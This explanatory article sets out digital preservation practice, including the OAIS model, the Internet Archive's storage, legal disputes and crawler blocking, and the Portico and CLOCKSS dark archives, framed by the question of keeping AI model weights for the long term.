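# Digital preservation institutions, the certification of trusted repositories, and the custody of AI model weights

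## What digital preservation is and how archives describe it

Digital preservation is the work of keeping digital files intact, findable and usable for decades, often beyond the life of the organisation that first held them. It is done by national libraries, universities, space agencies and charities such as the Internet Archive. A repository is an organisation that has taken on this responsibility, together with its staff and systems. The problem drew wide attention in January 1995, when the computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg warned in *Scientific American* that changing software would make people's documents unreadable. In the same years, scholarly journals moved to the Web. Rosenthal recounts in *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025) that libraries that had once owned paper copies now rented access to the publisher's copy, and so lost the means to protect it.

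Model weights are a newer candidate for digital preservation. They are the numbers, often many billions of them, that an AI model learns in training, and with the right software they can be run as a model. A developer that has replaced a model may have little commercial reason to keep its weights, but other people may want them decades later. Researchers may need the exact model behind a published result, and a court or regulator may need to examine one that contributed to a harm. Some users grow attached to a particular model. A model might also have interests of its own, which people could honour later only if the weights still exist.

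### Storing a file and preserving it

Keitel and Mitcham (2023), in *Defining the Designated Community*, a guidance note for archivists, mention a small CSV file (plain text with commas between the values) that lists the heights of a river. If a river authority recorded the heights in 1998 and someone in 2058 wanted to know how often the river used to flood, storing a copy of the file on a disk in a cupboard would not be enough.

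Digital preservation first requires that a file's bits stay unchanged. In the usual text encoding, the characters 2 and 6 differ by a single bit, so one flipped bit can change a water-level reading from 2.41 metres to 6.41. The file still opens normally, but it now records a flood that never happened. Archivists use the word fixity for the property that a file's bits have not changed since a recorded moment, and they test it with a checksum, a short value computed from those bits. Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues point out in *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (2005) that users open a typical archived item very rarely, so a repository has to run such tests itself because it would learn of damage too late if it relied on users to notice. The paper came from the Stanford team behind LOCKSS, software that independent libraries use to compare and repair their copies.

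The file must also stay usable while hardware and software change. A CSV file is easy to open because almost any program can display text. But to interpret "2.41", a reader must also know that the unit is metres, where the gauge stood, and what level counted as zero. If the authority had saved its readings in a logging device's private format, the reader would also need a program that decodes the format, and perhaps an emulator, which is software that imitates an old machine.

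Preservation also requires proof of what the file is and where it came from. An intact, legible table of heights could be a forgery or describe a different river. If an insurer disputes the flood history in court, the reader has to show who took the measurements, who has held the file since and what anyone did to it. This evidence is easy to record in 1998 but may be impossible to reconstruct sixty years later.

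These aims can conflict. Converting the file to a newer format may keep it usable but changes its bits, so the old checksum can't verify the new version. Only a record of the conversion connects the new version to the original. Every system Rosenthal and colleagues knew of that converted formats also planned to keep the original.

### The OAIS model

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from the Open Archival Information System, or OAIS, a reference model that space agencies wrote through their joint standards body, the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). Space missions produce data that scientists want to use long after the missions end. According to Dublin Core, a body that maintains standards for describing documents, the first edition appeared in 2002 and became the international standard ISO 14721 a year later. The third and current edition is ISO's *Space Data System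 Practices* (2025). "Open" refers to the open forums in which people develop the standard, and an archive that follows the model may still keep its holdings closed to the public. "Long term" means long enough for changes in technology or in the archive's users to become a concern.

OAIS is a way of describing a repository, which the standard calls an "archive", and it does not specify equipment or software. The draft of the current edition (CCSDS, 2020) describes three roles outside the archive. A producer supplies the material, a consumer finds and uses it, and management sets overall policy and often provides funding. Material enters and leaves the archive in packages.

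In the river heights example, the river authority is the producer. It negotiates a submission agreement with the repository about what it will send, in what form and when. It then sends a submission information package, which might hold the CSV file and a page of notes. Such packages often arrive without enough documentation, so the repository's staff check the contents, ask for what is missing and build an archival information package, the version they will keep. When a consumer later asks for the readings from 2003, the repository derives a dissemination information package from the archival one and can leave out whatever that consumer does not need.

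The archival package carries most of the weight of the model. Its parts are as follows.

| Part of the archival package | What it holds | For the river heights |
|---|---|---|
| Data object | The bits | The CSV file |
| Representation information | Whatever a user needs, besides the bits, to read and use the file | The text encoding; a guide to the columns; the unit and the zero level |
| Provenance | Origin, custody and changes | The gauge and its operator; the transfer to the repository; any conversion |
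| Context | Why the file exists and how it relates to other material | The flood-warning scheme; a companion file of rainfall |
| Reference | Identifiers | A permanent catalogue number |
| Fixity | Evidence against undocumented change | A checksum and the date of its calculation |
| Access rights | Terms for preserving, distributing and using the file | Permission to copy and convert; the licence for readers |

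Representation information needs representation information of its own. If the guide to the columns is a PDF, a reader needs either software that opens PDFs or the PDF specification, and must know English to read the specification. CCSDS calls the result a network, which has to end at what the intended users already know, or what OAIS calls their knowledge base. CCSDS also warns repositories against keeping a working program in place of clear documentation, because working software is harder to preserve than information.

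Adopting the OAIS vocabulary proves little. Rosenthal and colleagues objected in 2005 that almost any system able to store and retrieve data could plausibly claim to conform. CCSDS itself concedes in its separate standard for auditors, *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024), that institutions began calling themselves "OAIS-compliant" without a settled understanding of what compliance meant.

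### Why a repository must name its users

The designated community is the group of future users for whom a repository promises to keep material understandable. Defining this group was one of six mandatory duties in the 2012 edition of OAIS. The community is usually smaller than the readership. In one example collected by Keitel and Mitcham, NASA's Space Science Data Coordinated Archive distributes data to the public but documents it for people with a college-level education in a relevant science. Its staff generally do not help anyone else use the data.

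Nobody can test a claim that a file is "still understandable" until the repository has said who is supposed to understand it. A hydrologist who receives the river file with its guide to the columns can easily pick out the flood years, but a twelve-year-old who receives the same package may not know what a gauge is. The choice of community also determines the cost, since a broader community needs more documentation.

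The 2025 edition of OAIS makes the test more concrete by adding preservation objectives, which are specific, measurable things that users should be able to do with the material. One of CCSDS's examples is to process a dataset and compare the output with output saved when the material arrived. For the river file, an objective might be that a hydrologist can find the highest level in each year and get the same results as a list the authority supplied with the deposit. The hydrologist must do this using only the package and widely available tools. If the hydrologist has to ask the engineer who used to run the gauge, the repository has failed, because OAIS rules out reliance on named individuals.

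Practice lags well behind this. When the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership charity, polled people at a 2022 event on designated communities, the vast majority had no definition of theirs. Published definitions are often only a sentence or two long and name professions without describing what their members know. Some librarians dislike the idea of a designated community because they have a duty, sometimes a legal one, to serve everybody. OAIS does allow a repository to name "the general public", and a repository can also define different communities for different collections. The State Archives of Baden-Württemberg preserve most of their holdings for the public, but preserve the records of an earthquake monitoring station only for historians and geologists.

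### What can go wrong

Rosenthal and colleagues approached the subject from the other end and asked what a preservation system must not do, which is to lose data or delay access to it. They listed thirteen threats and asked every designer either to plan for each one or to say openly that the system does not protect against it. Several are technical: failures of media, hardware, software, communications and outside network services, and the obsolescence of equipment and of software. The others are natural disaster, operator error, attack from outside, attack from inside, economic failure and organisational failure. Legal orders are missing from the list, though later experience has put them near the top. The threats that matter most to anyone planning custody look like this in practice:

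- Media failure: by the manufacturer's own figures, a 200-gigabyte consumer disk of 2005 had a 7% chance of failing within five years. About one in 62 attempts to read the whole disk would hit a bit that the drive could not recover.
- Operator error: an administrator deletes the wrong folder, and the system automatically repeats the deletion on every linked copy.
- Outside attack: a worm such as Slammer spreads through machines that share a flaw before their operators can react, or an intruder encrypts the files and demands a ransom.
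- Insider attack: after the change of US administration in 2025, thousands of federal web pages and datasets went offline. Vicky Reich, who gave the 2025 lecture jointly with Rosenthal, counted this as insider attack and called that the biggest threat to digital preservation.
- Obsolete formats: in 2012 a British patient asked for an eight-year-old heart scan and heard that recovering the image would cost a couple of thousand pounds, because the hospital's computers could no longer read the format. Rosenthal, who discussed the case on his blog, thought it less simple than the press report suggested.
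- Loss of funding: a book can sit on a shelf through a bad decade, but a disk array needs power, cooling and staff every year. An organisation that misses the fee for its domain name can lose its web address too.
- Change of mission: a parent body goes bankrupt, or decides that keeping old files is no longer its business, and the repository loses the support on which it runs.
- Legal orders: a copyright owner sues, and a court can order the repository to remove files that are in perfect condition.

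A risk table that treats these threats as separate entries will understate the danger. Operators dealing with a flood or a broken machine make more mistakes than usual, and a hardware fault can push software into untested conditions. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that the usual reliability estimates assume independent failures, and that even small correlations can make them "wildly optimistic". The Digital Preservation Coalition observes that reported cases of serious data loss often seem to involve several faults together, such as trouble with the scheduled backup and a power cut. The worst case is a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a bad command, a bankruptcy or a court order, damages several copies at once.

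### The argument over formats

For much of its history, the field planned mainly around the risk of formats becoming obsolete. The 2005 paper lists obsolete formats as one example of one of thirteen threats, and notes that no production system had yet demonstrated the value of format descriptions compiled by hand. Rosenthal later argued, both alone and with Reich, that the profession had spent its effort on formats when the survival of the bits, funding and the legal right to keep the bits mattered more.

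Reich and Rosenthal (2025), in *Cliff Lynch's festschrift*, describe and oppose an approach in which a central registry documents each file format and monitors it for signs that it is falling out of use. Repositories record the format details of every file as it arrives. When the registry issues a warning, the repositories commission a converter and move their files to a safer format. Rosenthal (2010), in *Format obsolescence*, examined each of these steps and concluded that the approach misjudged the problem, because obsolescence is rare and mainly affects rare formats. Rothenberg had been thinking of documents that only one application could read, and whose format the application's maker could change at will. Many independent programs read Web formats, and a change that broke old pages would break them for everyone, so today's browsers still open pages from the 1990s.

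Rosenthal's economic argument, set out on his blog, is that preparing early for conversion wastes money. A repository that pays later can use the money now to save more material. The format may never become obsolete, and if it does, better tools will be available by then. At iPRES 2010, a conference of preservation specialists, he asked whether anyone in the audience had ever been forced to convert a widely used format to keep it legible. He reports in *The Half-Life of Digital Formats* (2010) that nobody had. One audience's answer is weak evidence, though these were the people most likely to have met such a case. Adobe's Flash, once common on the Web, became a harder test when software makers withdrew support for it in 2020. The Internet Archive kept Flash animations playable through emulation, which Rosenthal took as confirmation. But a very widely used format had still lost its ordinary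 software, and somebody had to write an emulator to replace it.

Jackson (2011), in *Format Obsolescence and Sustainable Access*, accepted that no format is truly obsolete while some program can still open it, but he thought this was the wrong measure for a library. Most readers of the British Library, where he worked, could not compile an open-source program themselves, as he could, so a file that only a programmer can open is already inaccessible to them. The disagreement is again about the designated community, because Rosenthal's test is whether anyone can open the file, not whether the people the library promised to serve can, as Jackson wanted.

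The case is stronger for people and money, although the figures are poor. Few institutions have an adequate budget for preservation, so time staff spend describing formats leaves less for collecting and protecting files. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* name deliberate and accidental human actions as the greatest threats to digital information. By 2025 Reich and Rosenthal judged legal threats the most critical, with two copyright suits against the Internet Archive in mind. They created LOCKSS to meet such threats, so they have a stake in the ranking. Nobody can check the ranking against past losses, because there is no good record of them. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2005 that institutions typically cover up data loss, and that they themselves knew of several incidents they could not cite. They proposed a no-fault reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation.

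Rosenthal states that his reassurance about formats applies only to those in wide use. A repository accepting files that only one organisation's software can read faces the problem that worried Rothenberg in 1995.

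## The Internet Archive, a public library run by one organisation

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library in San Francisco that collects web pages, books, recordings, television and software, and lets anyone use most of them online for free. The computer engineer Brewster Kahle founded it in 1996. Its headquarters is a former church, chosen because the columns recall the Library of Alexandria, according to *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive* (Hew-Low, 2026). Its stated mission is "Universal Access to All Knowledge", so its designated community is almost everyone.

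Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, listed its holdings in slides for a meeting on digital storage. The holdings include more than a trillion web pages, 56 million texts, 13 million audio items, 11.5 million films and videos, 3.3 million news broadcasts, and 1.3 million software titles, many of which visitors can run in an emulator. Staff and partners in 22 scanning centres have digitised 8.4 million books.

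### Capturing and replaying a web page

The Wayback Machine is the best-known part of the Archive. A reader enters a web address, chooses a date and sees the page roughly as it looked then. The Archive collects these pages with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. By Edwards's count, they capture about 800 million pages a day.

A crawler works through a list of addresses. It requests each page from the site's server as a browser would, saves the reply, and adds any links it finds to the list. Most pages consist of dozens of files, so it must also fetch the images, layout instructions and scripts. The Archive stores the replies in WARC (Web ARChive) files, large containers in which each record holds one reply with its address, the time of capture and usually a checksum. Capture therefore records some of the provenance and fixity information that OAIS requires, without anyone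 cataloguing the page.

To replay a page, such as a town council's home page on 3 March 2012, the software uses an index to find the capture closest to that date and retrieves the record from its container. It then rewrites the links to lead to other archived pages instead of today's Web, and repeats the search for every image and script. Those files may come from different days, so the reader may see the council's March headline above a photograph from April, a combination that never appeared on the live site. Anyone who wants to use a capture as evidence has to check the dates of its parts.

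The usual way for a site's owner to keep out the Archive's crawler is to list it in robots.txt, a small public file. This is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore. The owner can also set the server to refuse the crawler, or ask the Archive to hide captures it already holds.

### Where the copies are

Edwards puts the collection at over 210 petabytes of unique data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and its growth at about 20% a year. The Archive keeps it on 22,000 disks in the San Francisco Bay Area. The disks have more than 400 petabytes of raw space, about enough for two copies.

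For many years the Archive has used what it calls paired storage. Every disk has a twin in another data centre, and both serve readers, as Rosenthal described in a 2021 blog post. The arrangement is easy to understand because each item is an ordinary directory on an ordinary disk. But when a disk fails, someone has to replace it and copy everything from its twin, which takes longer as disks get bigger.

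The Archive is now moving to pools of disks inside a single server. The pools run ZFS, a file system that stores a checksum for every block of data and can rebuild a damaged block from redundant data on the other disks. This needs less manual work and frees a lot of space. Edwards adds that the converted systems rely on remote mirrors for redundancy and recovery. A pool can survive a failed disk but not a fire that destroys the server, so the copies in other places matter more than they did under the old arrangement. The Bay Area sites are poor backups for one another because they share an earthquake zone, a legal system and an owner.

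The most substantial copy abroad is in Canada. Internet Archive Canada, a separate non-profit founded in 2006, mirrors material from the Bay Area. Mills (2025), in *Internet Archive Canada*, lists data in three Canadian locations and 930,000 Canadian texts. Harowitz (2025), in *A crucial Internet Archive backup is hiding in downtown Vancouver*, describes a "full" backup there. Edwards describes the Canadian machines only as "mirroring content from Bay Area", without giving a size or calling the mirror complete. Archive-It, the web-archiving service that the Archive sells to libraries, tells customers in *Storage & Preservation* only that mirror copies of some partners' data may exist outside the main sites. Canada may well have a full copy, but the Archive's own figures do not confirm this.

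The evidence for full copies elsewhere is weaker. Harowitz mentions data centres in Amsterdam, Aruba and Egypt, whereas Edwards describes European and Caribbean sites that the Archive is still bringing online in 2026. The Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt used to run a public mirror. According to *Internet Archive*, a page kept by Archive Team, a group of volunteers who save websites at risk of shutting down, everything except the mirror's home page went offline around April or May 2023.

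Internet Archive Europe and Internet Archive Switzerland are also independent bodies. The Swiss foundation opened in St. Gallen in May 2026. The Internet Archive (2026) announced that the foundation would begin with endangered archives and, together with the city's university, AI models. The announcement describes new collections and does not mention a copy of the San Francisco holdings.

Volunteers once tried to build an outside backup of the Internet Archive, but the experiment closed after a few years, according to Archive Team's *INTERNETARCHIVE.BAK*. Much of the difficulty is scale, since one copy of 210 petabytes would now fill more than ten thousand 20-terabyte disks.

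### Money, control and succession

The Archive is a US charity, and Kahle chairs its small board. Its income comes from donations, grants, and fees that libraries pay for scanning and web archiving. Rosenthal, in *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026), accepts an estimate of $25–30 million for the annual budget. That is roughly $120 to $140 a year per terabyte of unique data, and it also has to cover staff, buildings, scanning and lawyers. Standard cloud storage from Amazon would cost about $250 per terabyte a year before download charges. Rosenthal considers that comparison unfair to Amazon, which also sells much cheaper storage for rarely opened files.

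The Archive keeps its costs down by owning its machines, cooling them with San Francisco's foggy air and tolerating broken disks. Rosenthal cites a calculation by Brian Wilson of the storage company Backblaze that if 2% of 30,000 disks fail in a year and each takes 15 minutes to replace, the work comes to 150 hours. Halving the failure rate would save perhaps $5,000 in wages, on disks that cost $4 million, so it makes sense to buy cheap disks and expect some to fail.

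He also accepts that the Archive will lose some data over time. Its web collection is a sample, so a missing page is far more likely never to have been captured than to have been captured and then lost. Money spent on making loss even rarer would leave less for collecting. The argument is convincing for a trillion web pages, but much less so for someone who has deposited the only copy of a file.

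The Archive does not appear to be certified under ISO 16363 or CoreTrustSeal, the field's main schemes for auditing repositories. It also does not appear to have published a succession plan. Its affiliates are obvious candidates to take over, but neither the Swiss announcement nor Edwards's slides mention an agreement committing any of them to do so. US tax law requires a charity that closes to pass its assets on for charitable or public purposes, but does not oblige the recipient to keep the disks running. Edwards reports work on a way to run a site of any size in other facilities, which a successor would need.

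### The attacks of October 2024

On 9 October 2024, visitors to the Archive's website saw a pop-up message from an intruder announcing a security breach. The intruder had copied a database with the email addresses, usernames and scrambled passwords of 31 million accounts. At about the same time, attackers flooded the site with traffic to make it unusable (a denial-of-service attack). Staff took the site offline. The Wayback Machine came back within a week in read-only form, and other services followed over the next few weeks. On 20 October an intruder got into the help desk's email system with access keys that staff had failed to replace, and replied to people who had written in.

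Kahle said the collections themselves were safe. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), he said that nobody had demanded a ransom, called the episode mostly embarrassing, and promised better firewalls. He said the British Library, attacked a year earlier, had still not restored all its services.

The Archive had shown that it could restore access fairly quickly when its holdings were intact. But these attackers seem to have wanted attention. An intruder who wanted to destroy the collection would have attacked the storage systems, and there is little evidence from this episode of how that would have ended. Most importantly, it is unclear whether someone with an administrator's powers could delete both copies of a file in California and have the deletion repeated in Canada. The unreplaced keys are a bad sign, since they suggest that staff lacked a complete list of what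 the first breach had exposed.

### Books, records and the courts

The Archive scans printed books and used to lend the scans under a practice called controlled digital lending. It lent one scan to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned. In March 2020, when the pandemic had closed many libraries, it dropped this limit for about twelve weeks. Hachette and three other publishers sued that June over 127 titles, challenging both the ordinary lending and the lending without the limit.

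The publishers won in a federal trial court in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September 2024. The appeals judges accepted that the Archive's lending was non-commercial. They still ruled that it was not fair use, the US copyright exception the Archive relied on, because the free scans substituted for books that the publishers sold and licensed. The Archive did not take the case to the Supreme Court. By then it had withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending.

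The order restricted lending but allowed the Archive to keep its scans, go on digitising books for preservation, and serve readers with print disabilities. Nothing was lost in the narrow sense of preservation, but ordinary readers could no longer borrow half a million books that the Archive still stored.

The record labels' suit put much more at risk. Universal, Sony and other companies sued in 2023 over the Archive's Great 78 Project, which digitises 78-rpm records, the fragile shellac discs of the early twentieth century, and puts the sound online. The labels argued that these recordings were in no danger of disappearing, because listeners could already stream them from licensed services. By March 2025 they wanted the suit to cover 4,624 recordings. At the legal maximum of $150,000 each, damages could have reached $693 million, more than twenty times the Archive's annual budget. The two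 sides settled in September 2025 without publishing the terms.

An award close to that size could have bankrupted the Archive and put its web pages, television and software at risk along with the music. Extra disks in California would not have helped, because the Archive would have owned those too, making this a common-cause failure with a legal cause. Copies owned by an independent Canadian body might have survived if that body had the money to maintain them and the legal right to keep them.

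### Publishers block the crawler

The Archive's trouble with news publishers began with AI companies, which collect text from the Web to train their models. Some publishers have sued these companies and others sell them licences. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab found that 241 news websites had disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported that the number had risen to 382 by May. Of these, 342 were local outlets, overwhelmingly in the United States, and many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers.

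The count is a rough guide to what the Archive has lost. Deck and Tameez looked for any of seven crawler names in each site's robots.txt file, but the Archive says it does not use at least one of them. A site that banned only that name would be counted even though it blocked none of the Archive's crawlers. But some publishers have gone much further than robots.txt. Mike Masnick's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (Techdirt, 2026) relays Nieman Lab's finding that the *New York Times* refuses the Archive's crawlers outright. The *Guardian* has had its article pages, but not its home pages, filtered out of the Wayback Machine. A search there for the *Des Moines Register* returns only a notice that the address is excluded, so readers have lost the older captures too.

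Publishers mainly fear that an AI company they have shut out could get their articles from the Archive instead. Robert Hahn, the *Guardian*'s head of business affairs, was chiefly worried about the Archive's APIs, which let programs request data in bulk. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes him as calling the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", because its data is less well structured. Publishers also have commercial reasons for restricting the Archive. Some readers use archived copies to get round paywalls. Free copies also reduce what a buyer will pay for articles, and Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI* (2026) notes that publishers want to sell their back catalogues as training data.

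Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the service "collateral damage" in a fight between publishers and AI companies. On its help page about the blocking, the Internet Archive says it limits request rates, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. Its terms of use allow only scholarship and research. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* explains that Graham also separates capturing a page from giving people access to it. He thinks the risk arises at the Archive's interfaces, which the Archive controls, so stopping the crawler from saving the page makes no sense.

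No publisher has been able to show Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. But publishers couldn't detect such scraping in their own logs, which would record only the Archive's crawler, because the scraper would request the pages from the Archive's servers. Large-scale extraction from the Archive has happened. In May 2023 Kahle reported that someone using 64 machines rented on Amazon's cloud had requested scanned texts tens of thousands of times a second and knocked the site offline. Those were out-of-copyright books, but an operator with similar resources could try the same with news. The designer Nick Heer, quoted in Nieman Lab's newsletter, pointed out that a publisher's robots.txt rules do not apply to the Archive's copies of its pages. The data editor J. Emory Parker thought the blocking was terrible and "also rational".

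Graham's distinction still points to the better remedy, which is to hide saved pages rather than block crawlers. The Archive can reopen a hidden page later. If no crawler saved the page and the newspaper closes, the page may be lost, and Masnick counts more than 2,100 American newspapers that have closed since 2004. The Wayback Machine's coverage was thin even before the blocks. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, estimates that the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15% of the pages that vanish.

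### Open access as a means of preservation

Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026) rejects dark archives because "history should not be hidden". The case for openness is practical as well as moral. Readers constantly use the index, the replay software and the disks, and they complain when something breaks. An open archive also makes losses harder to conceal, which matters because institutions in this field have tended to conceal them. But readers test only the items they open, so the Archive still has to check the rest.

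Openness also builds support, because people who depend on a collection are more likely to donate to it and defend it. More than 200 journalists signed a statement in support of the Wayback Machine in 2026. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the *New York Times* telling him that the paper's staff find material there that they can't find in their own archives. An independent copy that anyone can inspect also makes it harder for a publisher to rewrite an old story unnoticed (Fortune, 2026).

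Nearly all of the Archive's recent troubles came through its public side. Book publishers objected to lending, and record labels objected to free listening. News publishers fear what outsiders might take from the site, and the 2024 attackers struck a public website with 31 million user accounts. A closed archive would have avoided most of this, although it would still face risks from insiders, running costs and its own mistakes. Openness is also hard to sustain under pressure. One Techdirt reader complained that the Archive's new defences against scrapers had locked them out for 15 minutes after they had viewed two pages.

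The Archive can be more or less open, and it already restricts access to some of the items it keeps. Another Techdirt reader, who runs websites and has spent years fighting AI crawlers, proposed that news publishers send the Archive a private, embargoed feed for future researchers. The publishers would keep control of current access, and the articles would survive if a newspaper closed. Scholarly publishers already have a similar arrangement with the dark archives Portico and CLOCKSS.

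## Portico and CLOCKSS, closed archives for scholarly publishing

Portico and CLOCKSS are American non-profits that run dark archives of scholarly journals and books. Ordinary readers cannot open the archived copies while the publisher still provides the material. Each archive's contract with a publisher specifies the trigger events that will open the copies.

Portico and CLOCKSS address a problem that arose when libraries began renting access to online journals instead of owning paper copies. If a publisher goes bankrupt, or drops an unprofitable journal and takes it offline, all subscribers lose the articles at once, including those from years they have already paid for.

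Later research suffers too, because readers can no longer check the papers it cites. Many articles carry a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article's current web address. Eve (2024) explains in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* that when a publisher fails, a registrar can point the DOI to a new address, but only if someone else has kept the article.

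Publishers send their files voluntarily and license the archives to copy them. This greatly reduces the risk of the kind of lawsuit that threatened the Internet Archive. In exchange, publishers control access for as long as they provide it themselves.

### Who runs the archives and who pays

Ithaka, the non-profit behind the journal library JSTOR, launched Portico in 2005 and still runs it, with advice from a committee of librarians and publishers. By Portico's own count, 1,247 publishers and 1,294 libraries take part. Both pay annual fees. *Open is not forever* (Laakso, Matthias and Jahn, 2020) reported that these then ranged from $1,600 to $25,500 for libraries and from $250 to $82,000 for publishers. Portico now holds 41,692 journals and about 3.3 million e-books, in 2.8 billion files.

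Under its replication policy, Portico (2023) keeps a master copy of the archive in Princeton, New Jersey, and two online replicas of each package on different hardware in other locations. The National Library of the Netherlands has hosted an online replica since 2018, as Portico reported when the two extended the arrangement. One copy is therefore in another country, at another institution, although Portico still manages the whole archive.

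CLOCKSS, short for Controlled LOCKSS, is a separate charity based at Stanford. Research libraries and publishers founded it in 2006. CLOCKSS (2022) describes a board that represents 12 libraries and 12 publishers. CLOCKSS keeps copies on machines in 12 academic libraries, in places including Australia, Japan, Italy and Canada. The machines use the LOCKSS software to check and repair one another's files. Laakso and colleagues put the archive's holdings at 26,000 journals in 2020.

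CLOCKSS's *Participating Publisher Agreement* (2024) lists the 2025 fees. A publisher with revenue under $250,000 pays $265 a year, and one with more than $200 million pays $31,455. Publishers also pay 25 cents for each new article after the first hundred, up to $50,850 a year. The set-up fee, between $1,000 and $7,500, may be a bigger obstacle for the smallest publishers than the annual fee.

Libraries contribute to CLOCKSS according to their budgets for books and journals but get no special access in return. CLOCKSS acknowledged in an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) that nobody needs to pay to read what it releases. It therefore relies on libraries' sense of duty. Portico gives libraries a more selfish reason to join, because it opens most subscription journals only to its participants.

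### What publishers sign

Both contracts are meant to preserve the archive's rights even if the publisher no longer wants to take part. A publisher can leave CLOCKSS on 30 days' notice, but CLOCKSS keeps what it has already received and can still release it after a trigger event. Portico's *Publication License Agreement (E-Journals)* (2016) likewise makes the licence "perpetual and irrevocable" for files already delivered. A publisher that believes Portico has broken the agreement can seek an injunction or damages, but it can't cancel the licence.

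CLOCKSS gives publishers more grounds for withdrawing their deposits. They can withdraw if CLOCKSS closes or violates its own bylaws, or if it doesn't fix a serious breach, such as a security failure or corruption of the stored files, within 30 days of notice. If a publisher ends the agreement over such a breach, CLOCKSS must prove that it has destroyed the publisher's content.

One contractual dispute could therefore remove all twelve copies, however far apart the libraries are. The parties have agreed to this common-cause failure in advance. The risk is less serious for journals, because a publisher able to enforce the clause will normally still have its own files. It would matter much more if a depositor wanted the material gone.

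### Converting files or leaving them alone

Portico manages its archive centrally and standardises much of what publishers send. The text of articles arrives in many varieties of XML or SGML, which are formats for labelling titles, paragraphs, references and other parts of a document. Portico regularly performs two conversions on journals (Portico, 2023). It converts the text files to its own version of JATS, a standard set of labels for journal articles, and rearranges each publisher's package to fit Portico's own structure.

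The practice is mainly meant to make a huge collection manageable, so it doesn't depend on the fear of obsolete formats that Rosenthal criticised. For other files, Portico (2023) weighs factors such as whether the public widely uses the format and how other preservation services handle it. It considers it infeasible to monitor every file type for possible conversion.

A mistake in the conversion could damage thousands of articles in the same way. *Be in the Room Where It Happens*, a paper on preservation standards, explains that Portico therefore keeps all the files the publisher supplied, including page images, as a fallback alongside the converted text. The 2016 contract, however, allowed Portico to discard the supplied files after making its own version. The paper adds that ordinary tools can rebuild the whole archive as a set of files without Portico's own system, which a successor would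 need if Portico's software failed or its staff left.

CLOCKSS keeps what the publisher released and leaves most of the work of preparing it for readers until someone needs the material. It collects journals by crawling the publisher's website or receiving files directly. A crawled journal already has pages that readers can browse. A direct deposit may contain only PDFs, XML text, images and catalogue data, which staff must turn into a website after a trigger event.

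This saves effort on the great majority of journals, which may never need release, but it delays the discovery of some problems. Portico's software should detect a malformed text file soon after it arrives, when the publisher can still send a replacement, while CLOCKSS might not discover the same fault until after the publisher has closed.

### From a missing journal to an open one

The contracts define failure differently and lead to different kinds of access.

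| | Portico | CLOCKSS |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The publisher closes; it drops a title and its back issues; back issues are missing for over 90 days; or its service fails for over 90 days | The owner of all the rights consents, or no publisher has provided the material for six months |
| Who decides | Portico | The board, with at least 75% in favour and no more than two objections |
| Warning to the publisher | 30 days' written notice | At least two attempts at contact, 30 days or more before release |
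| Who can read it | Participating libraries; everyone, if the journal was open access | Everyone |
| Permitted use | Research and teaching, without bulk copying | Whatever the chosen Creative Commons licence allows |
| If the publisher objects later | Access closes once the publisher or a successor provides the journal again | The publisher can have the official hosts remove the material |

If a publisher's website failed on 1 January and never recovered, Portico would have to wait 90 days and then give 30 days' notice, so its libraries could start reading in early May. CLOCKSS would have to wait until July unless the publisher consented. Neither archive is much use to readers during a short outage.

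The CLOCKSS board first considers any information from the publisher, including whether the failure is temporary, and may ask an outside expert for an opinion. With all 24 seats filled, a release needs 18 votes in favour, and three objections block it. Publishers hold half the seats, so three of them could keep another publisher's journal closed. The rule also protects publishers from a hasty decision by the libraries.

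CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content*, a guide for its staff, sets out the technical work that follows:

1. Staff search the archive's database for every volume of the journal and copy the files, normally from the machine at Stanford.
2. They leave out articles with a recorded retraction or withdrawal. For direct deposits, they also run a script that compares the files with their stored checksums.
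3. If the publisher sent files instead of letting CLOCKSS crawl its site, they generate web pages for the articles, issues and volumes.
4. They send the result to host sites at Stanford and the University of Edinburgh, and look over the finished website.
5. They send the new addresses to the DOI registrar, so that old citations lead to the released articles.

This work has taken two to four weeks. The publisher chooses a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that lets others reuse a work on stated terms. If the publisher doesn't reply within 30 days of CLOCKSS's notice, the board chooses the licence. Anyone can then republish the journal under that licence, so a useful copy may survive even if the official hosts later take theirs down.

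According to the undated guide, publishers had requested every release up to that point. The board had therefore never used its power to open a journal whose publisher had vanished or refused to answer, which libraries would need it to do after a messy bankruptcy.

When Portico believes a trigger event has occurred, it tells the publisher and releases the archived content unless it receives reasonable assurances that the publisher or a successor is providing access. Portico doesn't need a board vote, so the process is simpler and probably faster, but participants have to trust one organisation's judgement.

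### Two journals that the archives opened

*Graft: Organ and Cell Transplantation* was an early test for CLOCKSS. Its publisher, SAGE, announced that it would stop providing the journal online. The CLOCKSS board declared a trigger event, and in 2008 the archive released the journal from Stanford and Edinburgh under a Creative Commons licence. Readers could use it without a subscription, fee or registration, according to the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI).

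Portico has also opened *Graft*, but Portico's *Triggered content* does not mark it as open access. The same is true of *BoneKEy Reports*, which CLOCKSS released after the medical society behind it suspended operations in late 2016. Under the archives' contracts, a doctor with no link to a participating library can read both journals through CLOCKSS but not through Portico.

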